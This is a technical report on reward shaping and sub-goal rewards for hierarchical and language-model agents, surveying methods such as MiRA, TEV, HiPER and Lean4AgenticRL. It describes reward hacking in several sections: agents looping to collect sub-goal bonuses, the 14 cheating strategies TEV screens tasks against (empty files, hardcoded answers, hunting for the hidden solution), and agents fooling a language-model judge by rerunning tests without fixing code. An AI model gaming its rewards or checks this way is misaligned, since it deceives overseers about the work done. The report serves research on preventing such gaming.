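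The method needed adjustment for neural networks. In PinBall, a network trained with the unmodified method settled on a poor policy, apparently because some of the extra rewards were ten times as large as the task's own. Multiplying the extra rewards by 0.1 solved this, and so did clipping them to between −1 and 1. Multiplying preserves the guarantee about the best policy, since a tenth of a potential is still a potential, but clipping loses it because the clipped rewards no longer cancel.

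Agents learned well even though the learned numbers were off by up to 20% in some places, but a model trained for only two passes over its data led the agent to a poor policy.

The placement of the sub-goals also matters. In one experiment, Lo and colleagues put a pool of lava on the shorter of two paths to the goal after the agent had learned that path. The agent switched to the longer path soonest if that path had a sub-goal on it, and took longest if there were no sub-goals near the goal. But before the lava appeared, a sub-goal on only the longer path made new agents settle for that path. The guarantee did not prevent this, because the agents didn't explore enough to discover the shorter path.

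Lo and colleagues expect the method to bring little benefit to algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). These algorithms adjust the policy according to the total reward that follows an action, and the extra rewards cancel in that total. This limits the method's use for language-model agents, which researchers often train with PPO or a similar algorithm.

### When the plan changes

Suppose instead that the designer gives the robot a bonus of 1 whenever it reaches the planner's current sub-goal. The robot picks up the key and gets 1, and the planner moves on to "door open". If the robot now drops the key, the planner goes back to "have the key", and the robot gets another 1 for picking it up. With γ = 0.9, a robot that does this forever has a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.26, which is more than it could get for a delivery worth 5.

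Giving the bonus for each sub-goal only once would stop this loop. But a planner can invent new sub-goals, so a robot that jams the lock might get one bonus for finding the porter and another for fetching a crowbar.

A potential removes the gain, even if it changes along with the plan. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential depend on the time t as well as the state. If the agent arrives in state s at time t and in the next state s′ at time t′, its extra reward is

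F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

As with fixed potentials, the proof works because the terms in between cancel over a run, leaving only −Φ(s₀, t₀). It shows that an agent can settle on a policy while the potential is still changing, which some researchers had thought impossible. Devlin and Kudenko also ran demonstrations with random potentials that never settled. When the potential changes, however, an agent that starts with the potentials in its value estimates, as Wiewiora proposed, no longer learns in the same way, because the starting estimates cannot include later changes.

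The cancellation works only if the program subtracts the same number on departure that it added on arrival. Suppose the cupboard containing the key has a potential of 1 under the plan "have the key" and 0 under the plan "find the porter", and the corridor always has a potential of 0. Suppose also that the robot can make the planner drop the plan "have the key" by blocking its own camera in the cupboard, which doesn't use a step, and that the planner returns to that plan once the robot is back in the corridor.

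| Step | Program stores the potential on arrival | Program recalculates it on departure |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the cupboard | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Return to the corridor after the plan has changed | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Discounted total for both steps | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 |

A robot that repeats the trick forever without delivering anything gets a reward of about 4.74 with the recalculated potential and zero with the stored one. A program that learns from stored runs can also recalculate the potentials safely, as long as it uses a single version throughout each run.

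The robot's own actions triggered the change of plan here, and the terms still cancelled. The calculation covers whatever sequence of potentials the agent actually met, so it makes no difference why they changed. But a few other conditions have to hold:

- The potential must be 0 at the end of a run under every plan. Otherwise, the robot could gain by provoking a favourable plan just before it finishes.
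- The agent's input should include the current plan. Suppose the robot usually turns left at a junction under one plan and right under another, and the junction has a potential of 2 under the first plan and 0 under the second. If the agent keeps a single value estimate for each turn, turning left will look worse by 2 for reasons that have nothing to do with the turn.
- All reward for sub-goals must go through the potential. If the worker also gets a fixed pseudo-reward for completing a sub-goal, it can still collect that reward repeatedly.

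Even when all of this holds, a change of plan can make learning noisier. If the new plan lowers the potential from 2 to 0, the robot's next action gets a penalty of 2, whatever the action is. The best policy stays the same, but the robot needs more experience to work out which actions are good.

An ordinary symbolic planner can supply the numbers for each plan, using a description of what each action requires and changes. In *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Devlin and Kudenko tested potentials from such plans with several agents learning at once.

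*Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) describes SKILL-LR, a method in which the reward also depends on the current sub-goal but may change which policy is best. In DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a locked door, a vision-language model uses an image of the grid to pick one of three sub-goals: pick up the key, open the door or go to the goal. A program written by a language model rates each step according to that sub-goal. Another network predicts the outcome of the run from these ratings, and the agent's reward for each step is the change in the prediction. The rewards for a run therefore add up to the last prediction minus the first, so what the agent learns depends on how good the predictions are.

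SKILL-LR learned DoorKey faster than an agent given only the final reward, although that agent eventually did as well or slightly better. SKILL-LR also learned faster than a version that rated each step against the whole task, which suggests that following the current sub-goal helped. In a longer task with two locked doors, only the final-reward agent trained reliably among the methods compared with SKILL-LR. The others failed mostly because of numerical errors, so the results are weak evidence of how SKILL-LR compares with them.

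A simple rule can misjudge the stage of a plan. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison trained the vision-language model on labels from a rule that checked, among other things, whether the agent was holding the key. When an agent opened the door and then dropped the key, the rule's label was "pick up the key", although the agent no longer needed it. The trained model correctly chose "go to the goal". With a fixed bonus for the key, the rule's mistake would have rewarded the agent for going back for it.

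### Two levels that learn at the same time

A planner and worker that train together face another kind of change. The worker's sub-goals change as the planner learns, and the planner has to learn what its commands lead to while the worker is still changing how it carries them out.

Suppose that early in training, the planner gives the command "go to the door" and the worker, still unskilled, ends up in the storeroom. The planner's stored experience then links the command to the storeroom. Even after the worker learns to reach the door every time, the old record still counts against the command. Dayan and Hinton avoided this by letting managers learn only from commands that the worker carried out, which discards a lot of experience.

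HIRO (Nachum et al., 2018) rewrites the old records instead. It replaces the stored command with one that better fits what the worker did. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) describes this as recording the place the worker reached as the sub-goal. The record now links the command "go to the storeroom" to reaching the storeroom, and that link remains useful as the worker improves. But the planner still has to find out which sub-goals the current worker can reach.

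S3, Srivastava and Jerath's own method, gives the planner an extra reward for choosing sub-goals with predictable results. The planner sets a new sub-goal every ten steps. A network learns to predict where the worker will be at the end of those ten steps and how widely the possible positions are spread. The potential is minus this spread times a constant. For example, if the worker sometimes gets stuck in a narrow doorway but always reaches a nearby junction, the planner gets more reward for choosing the junction.

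They tested S3 on a simulated four-legged robot, with five training runs per method. HRAC, one of the comparison methods, only allows sub-goals within a certain number of steps.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into a gap and cross it | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Push a block out of the way | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Walk through a maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

S3 had a clear advantage only in the first task, where a badly placed block makes the goal unreachable. This fits the idea behind S3, since predictability matters most when a mistake can't be undone. In the other two tasks, the differences were within the variation between training runs.

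Srivastava and Jerath write that the extra reward leaves the planner's best policy unchanged, but this is doubtful. Their potential depends on the chosen sub-goal, which is an action for the planner. As the previous section explained, an agent with such potentials has to add them back before comparing actions. Their algorithm omits this step and the discount factor, so the planner may end up with a lasting preference for safe sub-goals. That could be desirable in a task with irreversible mistakes, but it could also lead the planner to reject a sub-goal that is worth the risk.

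The two levels can also be trained one after the other. Lu and colleagues train the worker first, then train the planner in a simulation that contains the finished worker. If the worker can't reach a proposed sub-goal within the step limit, the simulation returns to the state it started from, and the planner learns that the proposal was useless. This keeps the worker fixed, but it also prevents the worker from adapting to new sub-goals the planner proposes.

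### Separate credit for planning and acting

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu et al., 2026) trains a language model to plan and act. At each turn, the model writes whether to keep or switch its sub-goal, then the sub-goal in words (copied from the previous turn if kept), and then an action. The reward depends only on the outcome of the task, so the agent cannot earn anything by triggering a new plan or completing pointless sub-goals.

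It is hard to work out which decisions deserve credit for the outcome. PPO and related methods estimate the advantage of each decision, which is how much better things went than expected. HiPER uses two value estimates to calculate a separate advantage for each of the three decisions. V_low(s, o) is the return the agent can expect in state s if it continues with sub-goal o. V_high(s) is the return it can expect if it chooses a new sub-goal in s.

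For the choice of a sub-goal, HiPER treats everything up to the next switch as one long step. In the simplest version, a sub-goal that lasts k steps and ends in state s′ has the advantage

(discounted rewards along the way) + γᵏV_high(s′) − V_high(s)

Suppose V_high is 0.4 when the robot chooses "have the key" and 0.8 when it has the key, with no reward in between. If fetching the key takes 5 steps and γ = 0.9, the advantage is 0.59 × 0.8 − 0.4, or about 0.07. If it takes 10 steps, the advantage is about −0.12, so training makes the model less likely to choose that sub-goal in the same situation.

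To assign credit to actions, HiPER compares rewards and values at each step while the sub-goal lasts. At the last step, it uses V_high of the state where the next sub-goal begins. The model therefore gets less credit for reaching a sub-goal in a way that leaves it badly placed for the rest of the task. This addresses the nearest-exit problem, where a worker left the room by the closer exit even though that exit was far from the goal, because an accurate V_high would be lower there.

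For the decision to keep or switch, the advantage is

(q − β) × [V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)]

Here q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it kept the sub-goal, and β is the probability it gave to switching. Suppose a new sub-goal would be worth 0.7, continuing is worth 0.5, and β is 0.25. The advantage is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 if the model switches and −0.25 × 0.2 = −0.05 if it keeps the old sub-goal. In both cases, training makes switching more likely in similar situations.

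Peng and colleagues tested HiPER in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. They also used other methods to train models with the same written format, which helps separate the effect of the format from that of the credit rule. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and GiGPO also compares individual steps taken from the same situation. The table shows success rates for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

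| Training method | Usual format | Format with sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | Not applicable | 95.3% |

HiPER builds on PPO, so the comparison with PPO is the most informative. Writing down sub-goals improved PPO by 13 percentage points, and assigning credit separately added another 14. HiPER leads GiGPO with the same format by only 4 points. Each method had only three training runs, and GiGPO's results varied by about 4 points across them.

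With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER reached 97.4% in ALFWorld, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO in the usual format. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, HiPER reached 83.3% and GiGPO 75.2%. HiPER's biggest gains were mostly in tasks with several dependent stages, such as finding two objects and putting both away.

Such a design risks teaching the model to switch sub-goals at every turn or never to switch. Neither happened in ALFWorld, where the model switched more often early in training and later kept its sub-goals for several turns.

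### How often to replan

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) weighs the benefit of a new plan against its drawbacks, which include computation, delay and the instability of moving back and forth between imperfect plans. The benefit is the expected return with the new plan minus the expected return with the old one, which resembles HiPER's switching gain. When the corridor closes in the earlier example, changing from the key to the porter raises the robot's expected return from 0.229 to 0.314, so replanning is worthwhile if the total penalty for its drawbacks is less than 0.085.

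In one study, Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from 2024, planned at different fixed intervals in two environments: a search through a partly visible graph, and Crafter, a grid world similar to Minecraft. In both, the agent did best when it planned at intermediate intervals, and worse when it planned before every action or not at all. In the graph search, the agent also retraced its steps the most when it planned before every action.

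This need not contradict Sutton and colleagues' proof that switching to a higher-valued option never makes an agent do worse, because the proof concerns true values and a language model's plans are closer to noisy guesses. If two routes are about equally good, small errors can make the agent prefer a different one at each step and waste time walking between them. An agent could avoid some of this by switching only when the new plan looks better by a clear margin.

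The best interval also depends on how quickly a plan goes out of date. A detailed plan gives clearer guidance than a general one, but a small change in the environment is more likely to spoil it. If somebody has moved the key, the plan "turn left, walk six squares and take the key from the hook" fails, but "get the door open" still applies.

The model tended to plan always or never, even when instructed to plan only when necessary. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 example runs with plans at varying intervals, then with reinforcement learning in Crafter. It learned to follow plans and replace them when circumstances changed, and it did better than a model trained on the same actions without the plans. Without training on the example runs, a model that could choose when to plan did worse than one that never planned.

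The reward in this training included a penalty for the length of each plan. A larger penalty made the model plan less often and more briefly, without harming its performance. The trained model could also follow plans written by people, and doing so let it collect diamonds, which no agent managed alone. These models are much weaker than current ones, so the best interval between plans may be different today, but planning still takes computation and can still cause instability.

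### Sub-goal costs beside fixed costs

A planner that can invent and replace sub-goals needs some limits that don't change with the plan. Yann LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an architecture with such limits. An actor proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores the predictions. The actor then searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. A configurator adjusts the other components to the current task.

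The architecture plans on several levels. The upper level uses coarse predictions over a long period, and its "actions" are conditions for the level below to meet, such as the robot having the key. The lower level's cost measures how far its predicted states are from meeting the condition. A sub-goal is therefore a cost that lasts only until the plan changes.

The cost module also contains an intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes and the agent cannot change by learning. LeCun compares it to built-in feelings such as pain and hunger. A designer could use it for safety, for example by including a cost for bumping into people. The critic, a trainable part of the cost module, estimates the intrinsic cost that will arise beyond the period the search can predict.

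If the agent adds fixed and temporary costs together, a large temporary cost can outweigh a fixed one. In the wet-floor example, the fixed cost of 10 makes the robot choose the dry route when each step costs 1. If the configurator raises the cost per step to 4 for an urgent delivery, the wet route costs 16 + 10 = 26 and the dry one costs 28, so the robot crosses the wet floor. To prevent this, the designer would have to limit the temporary costs or give the fixed cost strict priority.

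The fixed, intrinsic cost also has to be right. LeCun presents the architecture as a way to build AI that is controllable and kind. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that it could produce such AI only if somebody solves a hard technical problem about the intrinsic cost. A designer who wants the AI to care about people might train a network to judge how well people are doing and build its score into the cost. The planner would then search for the situations that score best, including ones unlike any in the network's training data.

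In Byrnes's example, the AI straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, and in their delirium they keep thanking it. The network might score this very well. Byrnes adds that the AI would not necessarily try to do this, just as a person may not want to try heroin even though it would feel good. But fixing the cost function in advance does not remove this danger, because any mistake in it also becomes permanent.

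*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes and suggests changes to the architecture that might address his objections, but presents no working system. Its author favours a separate component to encourage altruism, and would let the fixed cost and the world model change very slowly, so that people could keep checking whether the cost still measures what they intended. The essay also argues that the exercise is worthwhile even if nobody builds the architecture, because researchers will need practice in finding flaws in safety proposals that AI systems write.

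## Sub-goal rewards in the training of language-model agents

HiPER rewards a language model only for the outcome of the task, so if the model almost never succeeds, HiPER has hardly any credit to distribute among the model's decisions. Several training methods from 2026 therefore reward language-model agents for partial progress or penalise them for mistakes along the way.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes the usual arrangement as a sparse reward, a single score at the end, commonly without discounting. An agent that repairs software may run dozens of commands before it gets that score. The survey also covers process reward models, which score each step. The first large one was trained on many mathematical solutions in which people had labelled every step. Such labels are expensive, so the methods in this section get their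 intermediate rewards from programs or other language models.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Many language-model agents train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method needs no value estimates, because the rewards from the other attempts show what reward to expect.

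Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two pass and get a reward of 1 each, and six fail and get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

If the model passes with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate that with eight attempts per group and a 5% success rate, the model fails every attempt in 66% of groups and learns nothing from them. At a 1% success rate, this rises to 92% of groups. Even with 16 attempts per group, 44% of groups still fail completely at a 5% success rate.

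Many training programs discard such groups and sample new ones. This works if the groups are rare, but on long tasks they are most common at the start of training, when the model is weakest. Hu and colleagues ran an untrained 27-billion-parameter model once on each of a set of long tasks, and it solved about 3% of them.

A group with one success is only a little better. Its seven failures all get the same advantage of −0.38, so an attempt that went wrong at the last step counts the same as one that did nothing useful.

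Hu and colleagues also had two models, one untrained and one trained, each make eight attempts at 12 versions of a data-cleaning task. None of the 192 attempts passed, so with a pass/fail reward all 24 groups of eight attempts would have been useless for training. When the researchers scored how much of the work each attempt had completed, the scores differed within every group.

### MiRA

MiRA, a Google DeepMind method unrelated to the MIRA mentioned at the start of this report, trains agents to use websites. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) first looked at why existing agents fail on WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of sites such as an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. The most common problem, accounting for 42% to 49% of failures in the models they examined, was that the agent got stuck midway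 and repeated the same few actions. They reasoned that a reward for intermediate progress would help at this point.

The method has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and a screenshot of the first page and splits the task into sub-goals, typically four. If the task is to ask a sports forum for running shoes under $100, the sub-goals are to open the forum, start a new post, write the post and submit it.
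2. The same model checks recorded attempts and marks which sub-goals the agent has reached at each step.
3. A program turns these marks into progress labels between 0 and 1, using successful attempts only. Reaching the first of four sub-goals counts as 0.25 and the second as 0.5, with a straight line in between. If the agent reaches them at steps 2 and 6, step 4 gets a label of 0.375. The label reaches 1 only at the end of the attempt, so the last checks before finishing also count as progress.
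4. A separate network, the potential critic, learns to predict the label from the task, the agent's past actions and the current page. It can then score any step of any attempt, including failed ones.
5. The agent gets an extra reward whenever the predicted progress P changes.

The agent's reward for a step from s to s′ is

r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and α is a weight of 0.3. A step that raises the predicted progress from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore earns 0.075. If the predicted progress falls, the agent loses reward.

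MiRA uses a second critic to estimate the chance of final success and compares what happened after each step with that estimate, rather than comparing attempts within a group. Training runs for six rounds, and the tasks in each new round resemble those the agent failed in the previous one. The sub-goals, the checker and both critics are needed only for training. Afterwards, the agent gets the same input as any other web agent.

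#### How good the sub-goals are

The sub-goals come from a language model, so they might have little to do with success. Wang and colleagues tested this on attempts by an agent they had trained with MiRA. The share of sub-goals reached predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. This means that, given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random, the successful one has the higher share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. (A useless score would get 0.5.)

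Reaching every sub-goal was a less reliable sign of success. Its precision was 0.79, so 21% of the attempts that reached every sub-goal still failed, perhaps because the final answer was wrong. Its recall was 0.60, so the checker found at least one sub-goal missing in 40% of the successful attempts. The agent may have taken a different valid route, or the checker may have made a mistake.

Splitting tasks into six sub-goals instead of three raised precision from 0.73 to 0.85 but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.56. With six sub-goals, an agent is less likely to reach all of them by accident, but more likely to complete the task without reaching one of them.

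#### Results and the effect of the weight

The fairest comparison for MiRA is with WebRL, an earlier method without sub-goal rewards. Wang and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with each method, from the same starting point and with the same amount of practice. On WebArena-Lite, a checked set of 165 tasks, the model succeeded 43.0% of the time with MiRA and 35.1% with WebRL. On the full benchmark of 812 tasks, it succeeded 30.4% of the time with MiRA and 24.0% with WebRL.

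The advantage was largest on the code-hosting site and in the shop's administration pages, where tasks have many dependent steps, and there was none on map tasks. It was also smaller with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 41.2% against 38.8%. That difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The paper also lists much lower scores for commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those are far behind current models, so the comparison shows little about what commercial agents can do today.

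When Wang and colleagues removed only the potential critic from MiRA, success levelled off at about 35%, roughly where WebRL ended. This suggests that most of the gain came from the sub-goal rewards. MiRA scores each step by combining the critic's estimate for the next state with the rewards that actually followed. When they used the critic's estimate alone, success fell to about 25% in the early rounds, because the critic was still inaccurate, and recovered only to about 37%.

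The size of the sub-goal reward made a large difference. The table comes from a separate, more limited experiment, so its best figure is below 43.0%.

| Weight α on progress | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.3 | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% |
| 0.8 | 25.5% |

At 0.5 and above, the agent did worse than with no sub-goal reward. Wang and colleagues explain that it learned to prioritize progress on the sub-goals over completing the task. The useful range seems narrow, and a designer would probably have to search for it again with different sub-goals or a different model.

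MiRA also changed how the agent failed. The share classed as stuck midway fell from about 33% before reinforcement learning to about 21%, but the share in which the agent stopped at the wrong page or with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in all the trained agents. They attribute it partly to the reward for finishing and partly to the language model that judges success in training, which often checks that the agent reached the right page but not that its answer is correct. They consider stopping in the wrong place or with a wrong answer better than getting stuck, but it may not be better for a user, since a wrong answer is harder to notice than an agent that never finishes.

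### TEV

MiRA uses language models to guess sub-goals and progress scores. TEV, from Adobe Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, avoids such guesses by building each task backward from its solution.

In one task, the agent gets six months of messy sales data and has to build a clean database and two reports. To create the task, a program generates a complete and correct set of customers, products and transactions, which Hu and colleagues call the latent world. The program writes this data to files, then damages them, for example by duplicating some entries and deleting others, and keeps a log of the damage. The agent sees only the damaged files and the instructions. The correct result is known because it existed before the damage, and so are the correct intermediate results. The researchers made 1,170 such tasks, in areas from software engineering to quantum computing.

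#### Scoring progress

Each task has a list of checkable parts, typically eight. The sales task's parts include readable files, the right table structure, a correct table of sales, correct totals and a correct summary. After each of the agent's turns, a program scores every part between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the latent world.

Some parts depend on others. For example, the totals depend on the table of sales. A part therefore gets credit only up to the lowest score among itself and all its direct and indirect prerequisites. The overall progress is a weighted sum:

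Φ(s) = sum over all parts of (weight of the part) × (lowest score among the part and its prerequisites)

The weights add up to 1, so Φ runs from 0 to 1. On each turn, the agent earns 0.25 times the change in Φ, and it earns 1 if it submits its work and the work passes a strict final test. Progress starts at 0 and the changes add up, so the total for an attempt is

(1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ at the end

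An agent that finishes all the work gets a reward of 1.25 if it submits the work and 0.25 if it does not. In one group of eight attempts at the sales task, two submitted incomplete databases, five ran out of space for text, and one built a complete database but did not submit it. A pass/fail reward would have been 0 for all eight.

The program also calculates the advantages turn by turn. For each turn, it adds up the rewards from that turn onward and subtracts the average for the same turn number in the other attempts. Later turns have less reward left to collect, so comparing them with an average for whole attempts would make them look bad even when the agent was doing well.

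#### Testing the score for loopholes

An agent trained on Φ has an incentive to raise it without doing the work. Hu and colleagues therefore test every task with 14 cheating strategies before they use it. These include submitting an empty file or one with the right format but no real content, copying the input, writing in an answer that is right for only one version of the task, and looking for the hidden solution. They reject the task unless all 14 strategies score 0 on both the progress score and the final test.

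Other checks can reveal mistakes in the task itself. Two separately written solution programs must produce identical results. The progress score Φ must rise to 1 along a correct solution and fall when something destroys finished work. Φ and the final test share no code, so an error in one is less likely to appear in the other.

These checks rule out the strategies the researchers thought of. A model that trains on many thousands of attempts may find others, although this is harder when it is scored against a known answer than when it has to persuade a language model that the work is done.

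#### Change in progress or level of progress

Hu and colleagues compared several rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with each one. One version rewarded the agent for the level of Φ at each turn instead of the change in Φ. They tested the agents on 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Reward in training | Average score | Passed, single attempt | Passed at least once in five | GPU-hours per training step |
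|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | Not applicable |
| Pass/fail only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Pass/fail and change in progress | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |
| Pass/fail and level of progress | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |

The agents rewarded for the level of progress had the same average score as those rewarded for the change, but their attempts were longer and more often ran out of space before the agent submitted anything. This is because an agent rewarded for the level receives more reward for taking extra turns, even if it makes no further progress. Suppose an agent has reached Φ = 0.9 and spends ten more turns rereading its files. A reward for the change gives it 0 for those turns, while a reward for the level gives it 0.9 times the weight for each one.

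The two versions also differed in how they assigned credit to turns. With the reward for change, a turn got credit for later progress as well as its own reward, but with the reward for level, it got credit only for its own reward. Either difference could have contributed to the longer attempts.

The differences in pass rates also amount to very few tasks, since 11% of the 18 tasks is two and 6% is one. The saving in computation is more convincing. Training on pass/fail alone took nearly twice as many GPU-hours per step because the program had to keep replacing groups in which every attempt failed.

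The full method improved larger models more visibly. On the same 18 tasks, the number that a 27-billion-parameter model solved at least once in five attempts rose from three to five, matching GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Its average score was still much lower than theirs, at 0.40 compared with 0.62 and 0.58. On harder tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, its success rate rose from 4% to 10%, while Claude Opus 5 reached 52%. These gains come from the new tasks and the new reward together, so they don't show how much the progress reward contributed.

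### Why both systems give up policy invariance

Both rewards look like potential-based shaping, but they were designed not to meet the conditions under which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

The guarantee would defeat TEV's purpose. If the potential were 0 at the end of every attempt, the extra rewards would cancel, and all the failed attempts in a group would again have equal rewards. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential, so that a failed attempt that completed most of the work gets a higher reward than one that made no progress.

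MiRA departs from the conditions in two ways. It leaves the discount factor out of the change in progress, although training uses a discount factor of 0.9, and its critic for final success learns only from pass/fail results, not from the extra rewards. When Wang and colleagues trained this critic on the combined reward instead, it predicted success less accurately (an AUROC of 0.70 rather than 0.81), and the agent's success rate was 32.8% rather than 36.4%.

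The missing discount factor could let an agent earn some reward by going back and forth, as in the earlier doorway example, but the small weight limits the gain. If the predicted progress alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 forever, the discounted total is about 0.04, whereas completing the task on the tenth step earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

In the March 2026 version of *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues wrote that using milestones only as auxiliary rewards guaranteed that the milestones would not bias the agent against its main objective. The November version states that there is no such guarantee. The correction does not affect the main result, which is 43.0% in both versions.

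#### What remains in place of the guarantee

Both systems still define success by the final test and give progress a small weight. MiRA relies on experiments to find a weight that helps. TEV's reward formula also guarantees that a failure never earns more than a success, because a passing attempt always earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25. The total depends only on the final state of the files, so the agent cannot gain by undoing work and doing it again.

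This protects the ranking of individual attempts, but training has to choose between policies that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Suppose a cautious policy passes 10% of the time, and its failures end with an average progress of 0.9. A bolder policy passes 20% of the time, but its failures end at 0.05. Their average rewards are

cautious: 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33

bold: 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.26

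The reward favours the cautious policy, although it succeeds half as often.

Hu and colleagues work out how far this can go. If the less successful policy passes with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, and λ is the weight on progress, the reward can favour the less successful one only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.2 × (1 − p₁), so a policy whose success rate is at least 20 percentage points higher always has the higher expected reward. In the example, the threshold is 18 points and the difference is 10.

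This protection is fairly strong for a model that already passes most of the time, but much weaker for the tasks that TEV was built for. If a model passes 3% of the time, the limit is about 19 points, so with an improvement from 3% to 20%, the less successful policy could still earn the higher reward. That would happen only if its failed attempts completed nearly all of the sub-goals and the other policy's completed almost none. This is probably uncommon, since a policy that gets further will usually finish more often too.

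The weight of 0.25 also has no effect on the comparison when every attempt in a group fails, because each reward is then 0.25 times the progress score and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.25. Progress becomes the agent's entire objective. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it safe only because their score measures real progress toward a known solution. They cite a separate finding that agents trained with GRPO collapse in such groups if the extra reward does not match the task. A small weight alone would therefore not make a language model's guesses about progress safe in this kind of training.

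As a check, Hu and colleagues compare the pass rate with that of an agent trained on pass/fail alone. With the smaller model, the progress reward did not lower the pass rate, but 18 tasks are too few to detect a modest distortion. They also used a weight of 0.25 in every run, so there is no equivalent of MiRA's table.

### Penalties without bonuses

A designer can also penalise mistakes instead of rewarding sub-goals. Completing a sub-goal then earns the agent no reward, so it has no reason to repeat sub-goals or invent easy ones.

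*HIPIF* takes this approach. The model chooses its own sub-goals, and completing the task earns 10, but completing a sub-goal earns nothing. Simple rules subtract 0.1 from the score of a step in four cases:

- The new sub-goal does not mention any object or place that exists in the environment.
- The attempt succeeds, but one of its sub-goals ended with an error message such as "Nothing happens".
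- The agent takes the same action and gets the same result for the third time under one sub-goal.
- The output lacks the required format.

The rule about error messages applies only to successful attempts, where it identifies bad sub-goals that the final success would otherwise hide. Each step's score is the outcome score minus that step's own penalties. Even with all four penalties, a step in a successful attempt would still score 9.6, while a step in a failed attempt can never score more than 0.

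Removing the penalties from training lowered the success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters on three benchmarks of simulated household and science tasks, from 96.1% to 90.3% on ALFWorld, from 63.3% to 57.9% on VirtualHome and from 64.8% to 57.0% on ScienceWorld. Agents trained without the penalties also used more steps, partly because they repeated actions that did nothing.

The size of the penalty mattered here too, even though it was tiny compared with the reward for success. On ALFWorld, a penalty of 0.2 helped early on but made later training unstable, and 0.05 was slightly too weak. Penalising the first repetition of an action also made training less stable than starting with the second, perhaps because trying something twice is sometimes reasonable.

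Penalties can give the failed attempts in a group different scores, but they don't reward progress toward the goal. If every attempt fails, an agent that wanders without repeating itself gets the same best possible score of 0 as one that was a single step from success. The repetition count also restarts with each new sub-goal, so an agent could avoid the penalty by changing its sub-goal often.

#### Penalties as a guard on other rewards

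*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland et al., 2026) combines penalties with positive rewards to train agents that repair software and carry out tasks in a command-line terminal. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan in stages, such as finding the cause of a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. Another program translates the plan into Lean, a language for statements that a computer can check, and gives each stage a condition that must hold when the stage ends. The agent earns a reward for the stage if the condition holds and loses the same amount if it doesn't.

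A program can check some conditions directly, but others need a language model as judge, and the agent can learn to fool the judge. For example, an agent required to keep fixing and retesting its code could pass by running the same test several times without fixing anything. Wang and colleagues therefore penalized individual commands, using rules that detect repeated commands, commands that do nothing, and similar tricks. They gave no bonus for good commands because the agent could have exploited that too.

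The table shows the reward for a single step, depending on the outcome of the attempt and on whether the stage met its condition.

| Outcome of the attempt | Stage condition met | Stage condition not met | Step with a penalised command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

Every unpenalised step of a successful attempt earns more than any step of a failed one. A penalised command gets none of the benefit of success, so the agent cannot make up for the penalty by passing the task.

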